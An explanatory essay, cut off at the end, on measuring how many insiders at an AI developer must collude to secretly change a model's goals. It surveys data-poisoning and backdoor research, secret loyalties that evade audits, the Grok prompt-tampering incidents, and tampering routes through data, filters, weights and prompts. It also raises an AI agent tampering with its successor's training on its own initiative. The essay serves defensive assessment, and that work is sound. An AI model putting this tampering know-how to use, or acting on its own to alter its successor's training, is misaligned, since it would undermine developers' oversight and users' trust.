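# Collusion thresholds at AI developers: counting how many people it takes to change a model's goals in secret

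## What a collusion threshold measures

A collusion threshold is the smallest number of people who could change an AI model's goals by knowingly working together, without anyone else at the developer (the company that trains the model) finding out. The threshold is one if a single engineer could do it alone, and three if the smallest workable plan needs three people in on the secret. The measure belongs to the study of insider threats. Banks, auditors and armies used the same idea long before AI, arranging sensitive work so that a dishonest person would need an accomplice.

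Suppose a bank vault has two locks and a different clerk holds the key to each, so a theft takes two dishonest clerks. If the branch manager keeps a spare of each key, the threshold drops to one, because she can open the vault alone. It is also one if the vault has a service hatch with a single lock, since a thief will use the easiest way in. The same is true if the second clerk turns his key whenever a colleague asks, without looking at what leaves the vault. He takes part in the theft, but the definition counts only knowing participants. With that clerk on duty, the vault has a nominal threshold of two, which is its threshold on paper, and an effective threshold of one.

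A permission is the technical or formal power to take one step, such as editing training data or approving a release. A route is a set of permissions that together are enough to change the model's goals. The collusion threshold is the smallest number of people needed to complete any route, so one badly guarded route determines the threshold for the whole company.

### From two keys to separate duties

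Computer security researchers took up the two-key idea in the 1970s. In a 1975 tutorial on protecting information in computers, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed eight design principles. One of them, "separation of privilege", is that a lock that needs two keys is better than one that needs only one. They credited this point to Roger Needham, who had made it in 1973. Their examples were the safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the right command. The lock's owner can give the two keys to different people, so that no single lapse or betrayal is enough to open it.

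The owner can do that, but having two keys doesn't stop one person from collecting both. Businesses already used separation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive task so that no one person can complete it alone. David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney brought the rule into computer security in a 1987 paper comparing military and commercial practice. They argued that military policy was mostly about keeping secrets, while a business cares more that nobody falsifies its records, which separation of duties helps prevent. A purchase, for instance, breaks into ordering the goods, recording their arrival, recording the invoice and authorising payment. If a different person does each step, the books should match reality unless some of those people conspire. That October, computing and audit bodies held a meeting in response to the paper, which NIST's *Report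 of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records.

AI security has a similar imbalance between secrecy and integrity. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) observe that the research organisation RAND has already published a threat model and defensive framework for the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). They find no equivalent for secret tampering.

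### What counts as changing a model's goals

"Goals" here means what a model is disposed to do and for whom, whether or not it has inner desires. The term covers a wide range of changes, but not making a model slower or less capable, which is sabotage.

The mildest change is a slant, such as a model favouring one government in its answers. Banerjee and Aarne regard this as the easiest kind to catch, because it shows in ordinary conversation and a tester can find it by repeatedly asking about politically sensitive subjects. A backdoor, which is trained behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, is harder to catch. For example, a coding model might write secure code until it meets a certain phrase, and insecure code after that. Tests that don't include the phrase will miss it. The most extreme change is a secret loyalty, a trained disposition to advance a particular person's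 or group's interests while hiding this from the developer and users. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time lacked the awareness and agency to scheme for someone in this full sense, but thought that might change soon.

There is no sharp line between a backdoor and a secret loyalty. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* sorts loyalties by how often they are active and by how much freedom the model has in acting on them. A loyalty that is activated only by a password and makes the model insert one fixed flaw is hardly distinguishable from a backdoor. In the frightening version, the model looks for opportunities in every conversation and judges for itself what would help its principal (the person or group it serves).

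The experimental evidence so far concerns narrow loyalties. The agenda describes 2026 work in which Lamerton and Roger trained such loyalties into Qwen-2.5, a family of openly available models. Auditors who could only converse with the models failed to tell them from clean ones at realistic levels of access. Questioning a model directly never worked, even when the auditors knew the general form of the loyalty. It is still unknown whether anyone can build broad loyalties with current methods.

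A collusion threshold doesn't mean much until someone specifies which change it refers to, because the count depends on how easily the change can be hidden. A slant that every user can see is hard to hide from colleagues, even if it took only a few people to train, whereas a narrow backdoor could go unnoticed by hundreds of honest staff.

### Where the permissions sit

Pre-training is the first stage of a model's training, done at large scale on general data, much of it from the public web. Data engineers gather and filter the text, and pre-training engineers run the job. Outsiders can also influence this stage, since anyone can publish a web page. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher who goes by Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that fed the training of DeepSeek's R1 model, and that users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails.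 This required no help from anyone at DeepSeek. But an outsider can't control whether the text survives filtering, and Banerjee and Aarne think it is unclear whether such an imprecise method could instil a sophisticated loyalty.

Post-training, the later training that shapes a model's conduct and goals, uses less data and chooses it more carefully. Researchers design the example conversations and the rewards, engineers run the training, and outside contractors often write or rate the examples. Most of this data is private, so tampering with it usually takes an insider, who can also study the filters beforehand. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers, expecting attackers to come from outside, vet this data less strictly than web data.

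In the next stage, evaluation, an internal testing or safety team typically probes the model for dangerous abilities and misconduct, sometimes with outside testers. Some of the tools they use are AI models that someone has to train. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites a 2026 result in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor into a safety classifier (a model that screens another model's inputs or outputs), with so little loss of robustness that adversarial testing could miss it. The permission to train these monitoring models therefore belongs in the count.

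At release, managers approve deployment, engineers load the weights onto servers, and product staff write the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. Developers divide these jobs differently, so an assessor needs the names from the company's permission records.

Honest work at one stage can undo or expose what someone did at an earlier one. Further training may remove a backdoor, or a test may catch it. Crude edits to the weights are usually noticed because developers save snapshots throughout training and log the model's error at each. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about someone swapping in a whole doctored model, and recommend cryptographic signatures on every saved version. A person with access at only one stage therefore needs either a change that survives the later stages or an accomplice who works on them.

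### What 250 documents can do

One person could prepare enough poisoned text to plant a simple backdoor during pre-training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

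For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens (word fragments) out of 260 billion, or 0.00016%. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Whether the poisoning worked depended on the number of poisoned examples, even as they raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

A reviewer raises the collusion threshold only if they can detect the poisoned documents. If documents averaged 1,000 tokens, the largest training set would hold about 260 million of them, and someone who read 10,000 at random would have roughly a 1% chance of finding any of the 250 poisoned ones. Software can scan every document, but it can miss poisoned data too. Banerjee and Aarne describe a post-training attack, Phantom Transfer, in which a judging model failed to filter out the poisoned samples even after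 the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked.

These experiments provide less evidence about insiders than they might seem to, because no insider took part and the researchers controlled the data from the start. They do show that quantity is no obstacle, since one person can easily prepare 250 documents. Anthropic, which collaborated on the study, points out in its summary that attackers' main difficulty was getting material they control into the training set at all, rather than producing enough examples. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make the page longer. An employee who can write to the training data has already solved that problem. The remaining barriers are the other people and checks along the route, which are what a collusion threshold counts.

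The study made models produce gibberish on cue, which doesn't show that one insider can change a model's goals. In a related test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne read the result as suggesting that a small number of samples can poison models of any size, but the experiments stopped at 13 billion parameters, so they can't support a claim that broad.

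### Why the number matters for AI

Most frauds that separation of duties guards against cost money, but the worry about secret loyalties is that they could help someone seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the observation that even dictators need soldiers to obey and officials to administer, so anyone who wants to seize power must win over many people. AI that can do those jobs would remove that need. In one of the report's scenarios, a chief executive replaces employees with obedient AI systems, then orders those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him or her. That generation designs its successors to be loyal too, until loyal systems are running military equipment, and no other person need know about the loyalty.

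The argument assumes that AI will become far more capable than anything available when the report came out in April 2025, and that armies and governments will hand it important work. Doubting either assumption is a reason to discount the scenario. But the first step, installing the loyalty without colleagues noticing, doesn't require a robot army. The collusion threshold measures how many people that step takes. Automation also lowers the number, because handing an engineer's work to an obedient AI system removes someone who would have had to agree and might have reported the plan.

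Banerjee and Aarne rank insiders as moderately likely attackers, behind nation-states (which may recruit insiders anyway), and single out two groups of them. Executives often have the authority to override security controls and can pass off unusual access as business need. Junior researchers and engineers work directly with training pipelines, data and weights, and attract less attention. If a route required only that an executive waive a check and a junior researcher make the change, the threshold would be two, even at a company with thousands of staff, and some routes might require no more than that.

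### Grok and the threshold of one

The number can be even lower, at least for shallow changes such as edits to a prompt. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began making unprompted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt on 14 May had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company acknowledged that whoever made the change had circumvented its code review for prompts. Bloomberg Law reported in *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) that xAI had reversed the change by 16 May.

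The quoted passages don't say how many people took part, so the May incident is consistent with a threshold of one but doesn't establish it. An earlier episode comes closer. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recalls that in February Grok had briefly suppressed sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed a rogue employee who had pushed an unapproved change to the prompt. If he was right, one person was enough. (It is the company's own account, and a company has some reason to prefer a single culprit.)

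Both episodes were prompt edits and involved no training. A prompt edit takes effect immediately and lasts only until someone reverses it, and the result in May was so conspicuous that xAI publicly explained it a day later. One person could evidently change Grok's instructions, but making a lasting change that stays hidden is harder.

A model can also behave oddly without anyone having conspired to make it do so. In July 2025 Grok 4 turned out to be consulting Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* uses this case to illustrate what an undisclosed loyalty could look like from outside. xAI said the behaviour was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it, which would mean that nobody conspired to produce it.

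After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, set up a round-the-clock monitoring team and ensure that employees "can’t modify the prompt without review", as quoted by Cheddar. If employees can't review their own changes and reviewers actually read them, the review requirement puts the collusion threshold for changes made through the system prompt at two or more people. The promise doesn't cover training data or weights. As of October 2026, no AI developer appears to have published a collusion threshold for its models, though some may keep such a figure privately. Outside proposals don't give a number either. Forethought asks for security that holds against senior executives, and *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* calls for "zero-trust" control of the training pipeline, under which nobody, including executives, gets access because of their rank.

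## Deciding whose cooperation counts

Two assessors could report different thresholds for the same developer without either making a mistake. One might count the contractors who write training examples while the other counts only employees, or they might differ on whether a change has to stay hidden until release or permanently. Research on insiders at AI developers identifies most of the people and systems involved but gives no rules for counting them. Assessors therefore have to derive the rules from the definition of the threshold, and some of those rules are judgement calls.

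### What has to stay hidden

A change is covert if nobody at the developer who could stop or reverse it, other than the group behind it, realises what it does before it can do harm. Fifty colleagues might see that a dataset gained a new batch, but the change is still covert if they all take the batch for routine work. It is also covert if a log records the change but nobody reads the entry in time.

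A change hidden from the public is covert in this sense only if it was also hidden from the developer's own staff. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation on X, although xAI said that the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suspected fine-tuning or some other control. Outsiders can't tell whether xAI's staff knew about and accepted any such control, which would make it an undisclosed policy, or whether one or two people slipped it in, which would make it a covert change.

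The May edit to Grok's prompt wasn't covert either, because its effects were visible even though whoever made it could hide making it. According to The Decoder, New York Times reporter Aric Toler documented the strange answers the same day.

The assessor also has to set a deadline until which the change must stay hidden. A later deadline gives more people a chance to notice the change and so raises the threshold, which means a developer could improve its number just by choosing a distant date. A sensible deadline is when the changed model could first do damage. This is often before release, since models in internal use often have access to training infrastructure and safety tests. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) notes that Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it.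 A tester who would discover a secret loyalty in the fifth week of internal use could not protect the work the model did in the first week.

### Routes, by what they change

Every route starts with something that an insider could alter. Six assets cover most of the ground.

| Asset | What a change affects | Permissions the route needs | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The examples the model learns from | Write to a dataset and approve the new version | Data reviewers, whoever runs automated scans |
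| Data filters | Which examples reach the model | Edit a filter and approve the update | Filter engineers, whoever tests the filters |
| Training code | How the model learns and what earns a reward | Edit the code and approve the edit | Code reviewers, engineers monitoring the run |
| Stored weights | The model itself | Write to the weight store and sign the new file | Whoever checks the signatures |
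| Standing instructions (the system prompt) | Every conversation with the deployed model | Edit the prompt and approve the edit | Prompt reviewers, product staff, users |
| Permission system | Who can do any of the above | Grant or reset access | Security staff who review new grants |

The filters are easy to overlook because the model never learns from them directly. Banerjee and Aarne warn that someone could swap a filter for a less accurate one or sabotage its development. Even a small loss of accuracy would make poisoning much easier. By their estimate, an attacker targeting a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens would need about 287 million poisoned tokens to get enough past a filter that catches 99.9% of them, but only 29 million if the filter catches 99%. This assumes that 250 documents would still be enough for a model hundreds of times larger than any in the poisoning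 experiments. An insider who weakens a filter on web data may need no other permission, because anyone can publish text on the web.

Training code includes more than the program that updates the weights. Delaney and colleagues list the AI evaluators used in training among the things a rogue insider could corrupt. If those evaluators decide which answers earn a reward, someone who controls them can influence the model's goals without changing the data.

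Stored weights are easier to protect after training, when the developer can compare the deployed file with a reference hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the original. Banerjee and Aarne point out that this is much harder during training, because the weights keep changing and there is no stable reference. Someone substituting the weights might therefore need an accomplice after training but not during it.

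Routes can also combine. Banerjee and Aarne observe that a system prompt could contain the phrase that triggers a backdoor. Someone who controls the prompt could therefore activate a change that someone else made to the weights.

The permission system needs its own row because whoever can grant access may be able to acquire every other permission in the table. Google describes an effort to replace engineers' direct access to its live systems with tools that make controlled changes, backed by multi-party approval. Such automation removes many limited ways to tamper with the systems, but it may shift broader power to the people who maintain the tools.

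### Actors, witnesses and unwitting helpers

People can contribute to a covert change in three ways. Actors make the change, or use a permission to assist it, knowing its purpose. Witnesses would discover the plan during their normal work, so the actors need them to agree to stay silent. Unwitting helpers carry out a step without realising that it serves the plan. The threshold includes actors and witnesses but not unwitting helpers.

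Government security practice makes a similar distinction. NIST's glossary defines *two-person control* as requiring at least two authorised people, each able to detect incorrect or unauthorised procedures in the task at hand, so someone who is merely in the room doesn't count as the second person.

The assessor distinguishes witnesses from unwitting helpers by asking what each person would see in normal work, whether they would recognise it as unauthorised, and whether they could raise the alarm in time. A reviewer who spots something odd but accepts an innocent explanation is an unwitting helper. A reviewer who approves without looking is too, and the assessor needs evidence to know how often that happens. An employee who would notice but keep quiet out of fear counts towards the nominal threshold, because the plan depends on their silence, but not towards the effective threshold, because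 nobody has to recruit them.

A check that one person can skip adds no witnesses. Someone got around xAI's prompt review in May 2025, and Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* notes that the company didn't disclose who. If a single employee could do it, the reviewers weren't witnesses.

These distinctions also determine which permissions belong in a route. An honest engineer will start the training run anyway, so the assessor can leave out the permission to start it. The assessor keeps approval by a reviewer who would notice the change, because the conspirators need the cooperation of that reviewer or someone else who can approve it.

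### Six hands, two conspirators

Suppose a researcher wants a model to favour a particular company whenever a certain kind of customer asks for advice. He adds doctored examples to a batch of post-training conversations. A data reviewer reads the whole batch and approves it. A data engineer checks that the files are in the right format and merges them into the training set. A training engineer starts the run and watches for crashes. A tester runs the standard tests on the finished model, none of which involves that kind of customer, and a release manager approves the release based on the test report.

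Six people handled the change, but four of them did their jobs honestly and noticed nothing. This route takes two conspirators, the researcher and the reviewer. The researcher needed the reviewer's agreement because the reviewer would have seen the doctored examples.

Small differences in what people look at would change that number. If the reviewer read only one conversation in a hundred and the doctored ones were rare, the researcher probably wouldn't need his cooperation, and the count would fall to one. If instead the data engineer ran a scan that would flag the doctored examples, the count would rise to three. Adding a second release manager who reads the same test report would leave the count at two, because she would know no more than the first.

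A later audit doesn't necessarily add the tester to the number of people who must cooperate, because tests of a finished model can miss a narrow secret loyalty, as Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. Scanning the training data worked better in their experiments. A language model rated random samples of 100 training conversations for signs of trouble and picked out poisoned examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though less precisely than at higher concentrations. But 3% is still thousands of times the concentration in the 250-document experiments, so an engineer who scans the data counts as a witness only if someone has tested the scan on changes as sparse as the ones it is supposed to catch.

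### Stolen accounts, contractors and suppliers

When credentials are stolen, the threshold should count people rather than accounts. Banerjee and Aarne open their paper with a fictional operation in which Chinese intelligence officers trick several pre-training engineers into giving up their login details. Those engineers are unwitting helpers, so they are not counted. Nor is a colleague whose password an insider knows or can reset. If one person can use both the account that makes a change and the account that approves it, the threshold is one. The second account adds a person only if its owner would have to take part or would notice the misuse, for instance if logging in requires a physical key that the owner carries.

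The threshold would also be one if a lone outsider had enough stolen accounts. The number of conspirators who must be insiders is worth recording separately, because an intelligence service can easily assign more of its own officers but has to take risks to recruit someone at the developer.

Contractors count the same as employees, since the type of contract doesn't affect what someone can change or see. Delaney and colleagues treat both as insiders and recommend that developers report roughly how many of each have each level of access, including the ability to fine-tune a model or reach its weights. These figures show how many people could take part in a secret change, while the threshold is how many would have to. If 200 people can each change the model's goals alone, the threshold is one, but if only five people have access and every change takes two of them, it is two. The number of people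 with access still matters, because a group of 200 is more likely than a group of five to include someone dishonest.

Data suppliers are harder to count because the developer usually can't see how they work internally. Ten reviewers at a supplier may check every batch, yet one manager might be able to alter it after they finish. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to scrutinize outside data more closely, and say suppliers still lack good methods for proving that nobody has tampered with it. The cautious choice is to count the whole firm as one person until it can show who checks its work and who could bypass those checks.

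Users can also supply training data. Banerjee and Aarne note that if a developer trains on users' thumbs-up ratings of a chatbot's answers, attackers could gradually shift the model by rewarding the answers they want. One person might control thousands of the accounts giving those ratings, but would still count as one person.

### Cloud administrators and AI agents

A developer that rents its computers from a cloud company may give that company's administrators some control over the machines that hold its data and weights. An administrator who could alter a file without the developer noticing has the same permission as the developer's own storage engineers and belongs on the same list. If the developer checks signatures on equipment the administrator can't reach, the administrator would need an accomplice to replace a finished model. This doesn't protect a model still in training, because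 hashes don't work well there.

An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks such as editing code with little supervision) does not add to the count. Anyone who can instruct it in secret effectively has its permissions. Suppose one agent writes a change to the training code and another reviews it. If the same engineer can instruct both without anyone else seeing the instructions, the threshold is one, even though the records show an author and a separate reviewer. If only another team can change the reviewing agent's instructions, the engineer must get help from someone on that team or write a change that the reviewing agent won't catch.

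An assessor applying this rule needs information that permission records for human staff may not contain. Delaney and colleagues ask developers to report which commands their models can run, whether the models can expand their own access, and how much model-written code goes into use without human review. They also ask whether AI takes part in decisions such as approving a training run. If it does, the assessor has to find out who could influence that decision and leave no trace that others will read.

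It would be unwise to count an agent as a witness just because it might refuse to help with tampering or might report the request. Delaney and colleagues point out that developers also keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which lack the usual safety filters, and an insider with access to one may be able to avoid the refusal.

Finally, an agent could tamper with its successor's training on its own initiative. Both papers treat this as a separate threat, and an assessor should too, because dividing permissions among more people defends against human plots, and the resulting threshold is of little use in predicting what an agent might do unprompted.

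### What an incomplete list is good for

No assessor can be sure of having found every route. A sceptic could reasonably say this makes the number meaningless, since a real attacker may use a route the assessor missed.

Leaving out a route can make the calculated threshold too high but never too low, because the threshold is the smallest number of people needed across all routes. If the easiest route on the list takes two people, the true threshold is two or less.

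This makes low numbers much more informative than high ones. If one person can complete a listed route, the developer has a serious weakness, whatever else the assessor missed, and knows where to start. Fixing that route may not raise the true threshold, because another equally easy one could remain, but it closes a route that attackers could also have found. A claimed threshold of five shows only that nobody has found a route that needs fewer people. A developer that searches harder than its rivals may therefore end up with a lower number than theirs, so it makes little sense to compare two developers' figures without comparing their lists.

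The upper bound also requires a correct count for each route. Mistaking a witness for an unwitting helper will make the number too low, and so can treating a supplier as one person. Where it is unclear whether someone would notice, it is better to give both figures, such as "two, or three if the data engineer's scan works". Only the higher figure is safe as an upper bound, but the lower one is safer for planning defences.

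Testing can make the list more complete. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers hire or assign people to attack their systems as an insider would, including one helped by a foreign intelligence service. They also recommend giving regulators the details of insider defences in confidence, because a public account could guide a malicious employee. A list of routes is at least as sensitive, so the public may see only the number. In that case, it matters who outside the developer has checked the list.

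## Calculating the minimum number of people

An assessor who has listed the routes and knows who holds each permission can calculate the threshold in two steps. The first is to find, for each route, the smallest group of people who together hold every required permission. The second is to take the size of the smallest of these groups. Access-control researchers have worked on the first step for decades, usually for banks and purchasing departments. Their results also apply to AI developers because the calculation uses only a list of people and what each of them can do.

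### The formal definition

Suppose a sensitive task requires *n* permissions, *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* (Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, 2007) defines a policy by those permissions and a number *k*. The policy holds if no group of *k* − 1 people has all *n* permissions between them. In symbols, if *P*(*u*) is the set of permissions that person *u* holds, then *P*(*u*₁) ∪ … ∪ *P*(*u*ₖ₋₁) must lack at least one of *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ for every choice of *k* − 1 people.

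The minimum for a route is the largest *k* for which the policy holds. If it holds for *k* = 3 and fails for *k* = 4, then no two people can complete the route but some group of three can, so the minimum is three. Kuhn (1997) had already proposed the version with *k* = 2, which requires that no single user can carry out every step of a task.

Li and colleagues illustrate the definition with Clark and Wilson's four-step purchase, in which each step needs its own permission. Company policy requires at least three people for the whole task and at least two for ordering and paying. One employee belongs to both the warehouse and finance departments, so she can confirm deliveries and authorise payments. A colleague in both accounting and quality control can record invoices and place orders. Neither can both order and pay, so the two-person policy holds. But together they have all four permissions,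 so the three-person policy fails, which checking each employee separately would not reveal.

Under this definition *k* can never exceed *n*, because a group with one person for each permission is always large enough. A route that needs two permissions can't require more than two people, however carefully the developer distributes those permissions. To raise the minimum to three, the developer has to add a required step that needs a third permission.

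If nobody in the records has one of the permissions the route requires, no group of any size can complete it, so the policy holds for every *k*. This result more likely means that the records are incomplete than that security is perfect. Somebody or something approves the training data, for example, but it may be a supplier or an automated account that the assessor forgot to include.

The definition also assumes that holding one permission never gives someone another. This is false for anyone who can grant access, which is why the permission system has its own route. It can also be false where permissions are attached to roles, as they usually are in companies, because a senior role often inherits all the permissions of the junior roles below it. The assessor therefore needs to list every permission that each person has through any role before doing the calculation.

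### Five duties and three conspirators

Our example is an invented developer with seven relevant employees. On route 1, the conspirators add doctored examples to the training data. They need five permissions: writing data (D), approving data (A), launching the training run (L), signing off the evaluation (E) and releasing the model (R). We assume that anyone using one of these permissions would recognise the tampering. This includes the engineer who launches the run, because the developer makes its engineers read a summary of the data changes first.

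| Person | Write data (D) | Approve data (A) | Launch run (L) | Sign off evaluation (E) | Release model (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | | Yes | | |
| Ben | Yes | Yes | | | |
| Chi | | Yes | Yes | | |
| Dev | | | | Yes | |
| Eva | | | | Yes | Yes |
| Fay | | | | | Yes |
| Gus | | | Yes | | Yes |

The route takes at least three people, even though the company's process document lists five duties. Ben can write and approve the data, Gus can launch the run and release the model, and Eva can sign off the evaluation. Two people aren't enough because nobody holds more than two of the five permissions, so any pair has at most four.

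Of the 35 possible groups of three, five can complete the route:

- Ben, Gus and Eva
- Ben, Gus and Dev
- Ana, Ben and Eva
- Ana, Chi and Eva
- Ben, Chi and Eva

Each of these groups includes Ben or Eva, so the developer can focus on their permissions. If Ben could no longer approve data and Eva could no longer release models, the route would require four people.

Now suppose the developer introduces a no-self-approval rule, so whoever writes a batch of data may not approve it. This rules out both groups that include Gus, because in both, Ben approves data he wrote. The number of groups that could carry out the plan falls from five to three, but the minimum is still three people. For example, Ana can write the data and launch the run, Ben can approve the data, and Eva can sign off and release the model. A similar rule barring whoever signs off the evaluation from releasing the model would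 raise the minimum to four.

These results depend heavily on the judgements about who would notice. If the engineers launched runs without reading anything, they would be unwitting helpers, and the route would no longer need a colluder who can launch runs. Ben and Eva have the other four permissions between them, so the minimum would be two. The no-self-approval rule on data would then make a difference by raising the minimum back to three.

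### The set-covering problem

Finding the smallest group for one route is an old problem in computer science called set covering. Given a collection of elements and some sets that each contain a few of them, the goal is to find the fewest sets that together contain every element. Here the elements are the required permissions, and each person is the set of permissions they hold. *A Multivariate Approach for Checking Resiliency in Access Control* (Crampton, Gutin and Watrigant, 2016) notes that determining whether some team of limited size has access to everything it needs is equivalent to set covering.

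Li and colleagues used the connection in the other direction to prove that the problem is hard. They showed that any set-covering puzzle can be turned into a permissions table by making each element a permission and each set an employee. If *B* sets are enough to cover everything, then *B* employees are enough to break the policy with *k* = *B* + 1. A fast method that worked on every permissions table would therefore solve every set-covering puzzle quickly, and nobody has found a fast method for set covering in decades of trying.

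Checking whether the policy holds is coNP-complete. "coNP" means that a "no" answer has a proof that is quick to check, and "complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as any other problem in coNP. Naming *k* − 1 people who together hold all the necessary permissions proves that the policy fails, and anyone with the permission records can check this quickly. Proving that the policy holds requires ruling out every such group, and no general shortcut is known. *The Authorization Policy Existence Problem* (2016) gives the same informal explanation for the difficulty.

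An employee who thinks a developer's threshold is lower than advertised can show it with a short list of names. A developer claiming a threshold of at least four generally has no equally short proof, so an outside assessor needs the permission records and has to rerun the calculation. Quick approximate methods, such as repeatedly adding whoever brings the most missing permissions, can return a larger group than necessary. That group could still complete the route, but reporting its size as the threshold may make the developer look safer than it is.

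### How large a company a computer can handle

The cases that matter here are much easier than the worst cases that complexity results describe, because when *k* is small, a computer can try every group. To check that no single person can complete a route, it goes through the employees one by one. For a company with 1,000 relevant staff, ruling out pairs means checking 499,500 of them, and ruling out groups of three means checking about 166 million. Both are easy for an ordinary computer. Groups of four are harder, at about 41 billion. Li and colleagues make the general point that the time grows exponentially only with *k*, and more slowly with the number of users and roles.

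A better method relies on the fact that a route usually needs few permissions. The computer first records every combination of permissions that one person holds, then every combination that two people can reach by merging theirs, then three people, and stops as soon as the full set appears. The number of people at that point is the minimum. With ten permissions, the table of results never exceeds 1,024 combinations, including the empty one. Employees with identical permissions are interchangeable, so the computer needs to consider only one of each kind.

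The size of the company hardly matters with this method. Li and colleagues mention a European bank with about 40,000 users and 1,300 roles. If a route required ten permissions, the bank's users would fall into at most 1,023 groups according to which of the ten they held, excluding users who held none. Crampton and colleagues prove that the problem stays manageable whenever the number of permissions is small, and they expect organisations to have many more users than a task has permissions. However, each extra permission doubles the number of combinations, so if an assessor divided a route into 50 tiny permissions, it would need a different approach.

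The published measurements cover small cases. Wang and Li (2007), in *Direct Static Enforcement of High-Level Security Policies*, wrote a Java program and ran it on a Pentium 4 workstation. The program took 47 milliseconds to check a policy with 10 users and 5 permissions. With 10 permissions, it took 1.0 seconds for 10 users, 5.8 seconds for 20 and 97.7 seconds for 40. Another 40-user case, in which the policy failed, took only 5.7 seconds, presumably because the program could stop at the first group that violated the policy.

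Wang and Li acknowledge that their program doesn't scale very well. But it was solving a harder problem than counting people. Their policies could require specific qualifications, such as two clerks plus either a treasurer or a manager, and the program had to check these for each group it considered. One of its time-savers is useful for the simpler count too: if one person holds every relevant permission that another does, the second can be left out. At the invented developer, Eva can do everything Dev can, and either Eva or Gus can do everything Fay can, so a program could find the minimum for route 1 from the other five people. (It would then miss the group of Ben, Gus and Dev, so an investigator who wants every possible group shouldn't use this trick.)

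General-purpose solvers have since become a realistic option for routes with many permissions. *The PACE 2025 Parameterized Algorithms and Computational Experiments Challenge* (Grobler and Siebertz) reports on a competition that included hitting set, which becomes set covering if one swaps the elements and the sets. Each program had 30 minutes per puzzle on a single processor core to find a provably optimal solution. The two leading programs each solved 79 of the 100 puzzles in the final test. The 15 that no team solved all came from one type of random network. The puzzles came from sources such as road maps and social networks rather than companies' access records, so the success rate is weak evidence of what an assessor should expect. But it would be surprising if a route with five or ten permissions caused any trouble.

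### Changing jobs halfway through

So far the calculation has been based on who holds which permissions at one moment. Static enforcement works the same way, with the developer handing out permissions so that no group smaller than *k* ever has all of them at once. Dynamic enforcement records who performed each step on a particular item and blocks anyone whose next step would break the rules. The no-self-approval rule is dynamic, so Ben may hold permission both to write data and to approve it, as long as he never uses both on the same batch.

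Li and colleagues show how someone can get past a static check. Bob has permission to order goods, and places an order. The company then replaces that permission with permission to authorise payments, so Bob can authorise payment for his own earlier order. He carried out both steps alone, but a check of the records would have found nothing wrong on any day because he never held both permissions at once. Li and colleagues suggest that the company could clear all unfinished orders before it changes someone's permission, or keep a history for those orders.

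Training a model can take months, so people may change jobs before it is finished. Suppose that Ben, at the invented developer, writes and approves a doctored batch of data in March. In April he moves to the evaluation team, losing both data permissions and gaining the power to sign off evaluations. Gus launches the training run, Ben signs off the finished model, and Gus releases it. Two people have completed route 1, but the minimum calculated from the permission records would be three both before and after Ben's move. The group might be Ben, Gus and Eva before the move, and Ana, Chi and Eva after it.

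The safest static calculation therefore counts every permission a person held at any time between the first step of the route and the end of the period in which the change must stay hidden. Ben then holds three of the five permissions and Gus holds the other two, so the calculation correctly gives a minimum of two people. This method can give too low a number because it ignores the order of events. For example, someone who gains permission to write data after the training run has finished can't use it to change that run. An assessor can correct for this where the dates are reliable.

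The no-self-approval rule would have stopped Ben and Gus, because Ben approved his own data. With the rule in place, the route takes three people even after counting everything Ben held. A dynamic rule can only rule out some ways of completing a route, so it never lowers the minimum, but it only works if the system records people's actions correctly. The history has to stay linked to Ben when he changes teams or accounts, and to the batch even if someone copies it under another name.

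The term "dynamic separation of duties" can be misleading in security documents. Li and colleagues warn that the American standard for role-based access uses "dynamic" for a weaker rule, which stops someone from activating two conflicting roles in the same login session. An employee could log in as a data writer, add the batch, log out, and log in again as an approver. The rule limits what someone can do by mistake or what a thief can do with one hijacked session, but it doesn't make the employee find an accomplice. An assessor who reads that a developer uses dynamic separation of duties needs to ask whether the system keeps track of what people did in earlier sessions.

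### Limiting how many duties one person holds

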